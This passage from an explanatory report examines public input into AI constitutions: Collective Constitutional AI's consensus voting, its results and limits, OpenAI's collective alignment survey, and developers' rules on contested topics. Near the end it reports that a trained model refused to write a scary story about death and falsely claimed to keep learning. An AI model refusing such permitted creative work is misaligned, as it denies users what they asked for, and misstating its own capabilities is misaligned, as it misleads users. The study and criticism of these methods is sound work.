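| Explain both sides of a local dispute | 90% | 88% | 89% | 0.79 | yes |
| Never joke about local politics | 100% | 70% | 89% | 0.70 | no |
| Put clean air before convenience | 95% | 40% | 76% | 0.38 | no |
| Put drivers' access before clean air | 30% | 90% | 51% | 0.27 | no |

The first two statements have the same overall support, but the second fails because nearly a third of the smaller group does not agree with it. The main advantage of selecting by agreement across groups is that a large group cannot impose a rule on a smaller one just by outvoting it. A model with one set of defaults has to serve both groups, and people are more likely to accept rules that their own group supported. People who disagree about cars may still agree on how a model should handle the disagreement,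 as in the first row.

Three people then merged similar statements, and the team reworded the results as instructions to the judge. The final list had 75 principles.

### How the two models differed

The researchers trained two models in the same way, except that one used the public's principles and the other used the 58 that Anthropic used for its Claude models. The two lists shared about half of their concepts. The public's list had more about objectivity and access for people with disabilities, and more of its principles encouraged good behaviour instead of discouraging bad behaviour.

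| Measure | Public's principles | Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo score) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo score) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The Elo scores summarise how often human raters preferred each model, from 500 comparisons per pair of models. The difference in harmlessness was only just statistically significant, and a gap of 22 points means winning about 53% of comparisons. (The paper's own table labels this row "harmfulness", but the text treats a higher score as better.)

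The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. The reduction was comparatively large for disability, which fits the emphasis on access in the public's principles. But the researchers report only one model per constitution, so chance differences between training runs could explain part of the result.

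On OpinionQA, the balance between liberal and conservative opinions did not measurably change. But the model trained on the public's principles gave answers that were two to three percentage points less representative of every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often. Public input therefore slightly reduced distributional pluralism. That result seems consistent with what participants wanted, because they had voted for an impartial model, which is different from one that reproduces their own opinions.

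The same model answered factual questions more directly. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was real, while the other model responded that it had no view. The researchers wrote some of these prompts to bring out differences between the lists, so the examples do not show how often the models differed in ordinary use.

### Where minority views drop out

The consensus rule gives each opinion group something like a veto but doesn't give any group a share of the principles. In the table, the smaller group can block the statement about clean air but cannot get its own statement about drivers accepted. Two real statements also failed because neither had enough support across the groups. One put the common good before individual rights, and the other put individual liberty before collective welfare. The constitution therefore has no rule for choosing between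 these priorities. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the whole process as a kind of majority rule, which fits the outcome for small minorities better than it fits the scoring formula.

Also, only the groups that the algorithm finds can veto a statement. If everyone else agrees with a statement, blocking it takes about 28% of the smaller group, or roughly 107 people, which is nearly 10% of all participants. If the opponents are spread evenly across both groups, it takes 15% of all participants. A religious minority that makes up 2% of the population could therefore object unanimously without blocking the statement. Finding more groups would protect more minorities, but fewer statements would pass, because each extra group adds another factor to the product. For example, if five groups each agree at 90%, the score is only 0.59.

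Many statements could also have fallen on either side of the cutoff by chance. If participants had spread their votes evenly, each of the 275 statements would have received about 139 votes, and a score near 0.72 would have had a standard error of about 0.05. The median score was 0.70, which is within one standard error of 0.72.

Merging statements can remove part of what a person meant. One participant wanted the AI to "show concern for all" and to stick to facts without adding its opinion. The researchers combined this with a similar statement into "stick with facts over opinion", which left out the concern for all. They also gave every principle equal weight, although they recognised that some probably mattered more to people than others. The principle about disabilities is one of 75, so it may have little influence on a reward model that learns from all of them.

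The public's principles may also have won broad agreement partly because they were vague. Few people would vote against a model being "respectful", but supporters and opponents of a car ban might disagree about which answer was more respectful. Huang and colleagues measured polarisation as 1 minus the gap between the shares agreeing and disagreeing. The median was 0.25, equivalent to a split of about 88–12 if nobody passes. They take this as a sign that public participation could transcend partisan divides, but acknowledge that people may agree on a general principle and disagree about how to apply it.

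The AI judge has to settle those disagreements using its own interpretation of the principles. One principle was "Choose the response that is least scary", and the resulting model refused to write a scary story about death. Whoever proposed the rule may only have wanted an AI that doesn't frighten people. Another principle favoured responses that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement". When a user asked whether it could learn new things, the model replied "Absolutely!" and said it continuously learned and improved, which is misleading for a model whose training has finished.

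More specific principles would leave the judge less to decide. *C3AI* (2025) cites earlier work in which a few general principles produced fairly harmless assistants, but specific ones gave finer control over behaviour. It also notes that nobody had investigated how closely models trained this way follow individual principles in their constitutions. Collective Constitutional AI did not measure this, and it used the same set of harmful prompts to train both models. Those prompts may have given the judge few chances to apply principles about subjects like disability.

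It is also unclear whether any demographic minority was outvoted, because the researchers did not break down the votes by demographic group, for privacy reasons.

### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared it with the preferences of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each participant saw between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four answers to each. As in Community Alignment, the researchers generated three of the answers to cover different opinions, and the fourth was an ordinary model response.

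A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time, particularly on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is an imperfect measure of support for the Spec because the ranking model had been trained on human preference data. Some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than the written rules.

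OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the study, describes how OpenAI responded to the results. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience about any topic, politician or party, as long as it does not exploit people's individual or demographic characteristics to manipulate them. Many participants also wanted to allow more political content tailored to particular people. OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting, and its *Political campaigning restrictions* prohibit individualised campaign messages even when a person reviews them first. A large share of participants supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI deferred that change until it had done more work on safeguards.

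In Coyne's terms, the participants provided evidence while OpenAI kept the authority. OpenAI did not ask them whether the final proposals matched what they meant. It also looked for shared preferences and left disagreement for future research, so the study offers little to minorities with different preferences. The company suggests that later work could define several sets of defaults for different perspectives, which might help such groups more than changing a single set. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a continuing investment.

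Public input also needs repeating because values change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates people whose personal assistants pull them towards a record of their past values. If that pull doesn't adapt, people may keep values that no longer suit their circumstances. The simulation applies only by analogy to a shared constitution, but principles that Americans approved in 2023 could similarly become outdated.

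### What developers' rules require on contested questions

*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists two rules from the February 2025 Model Spec that deal with contested questions. The model should assume an objective point of view, which in practice means describing the significant positions fairly without giving weak claims false balance. It should also present perspectives from any point on an opinion spectrum when a user asks for them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list changes for the August 2026 version concerning teenagers, false premises and the model's own capabilities, but no specific change to either rule.

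Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, takes a similar approach. Under it, Claude should give balanced information where reasonable people disagree and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. Claude should also be able to argue well for positions it doesn't hold, and should speak plainly where the evidence is clear.

Both companies therefore want something close to Overton pluralism by default, with steerability on request. Neither set of rules specifies how often a model should take each side across many answers. So a model could give balanced advice about the car ban whenever asked and still support the ban in every debating speech when the user named no side.
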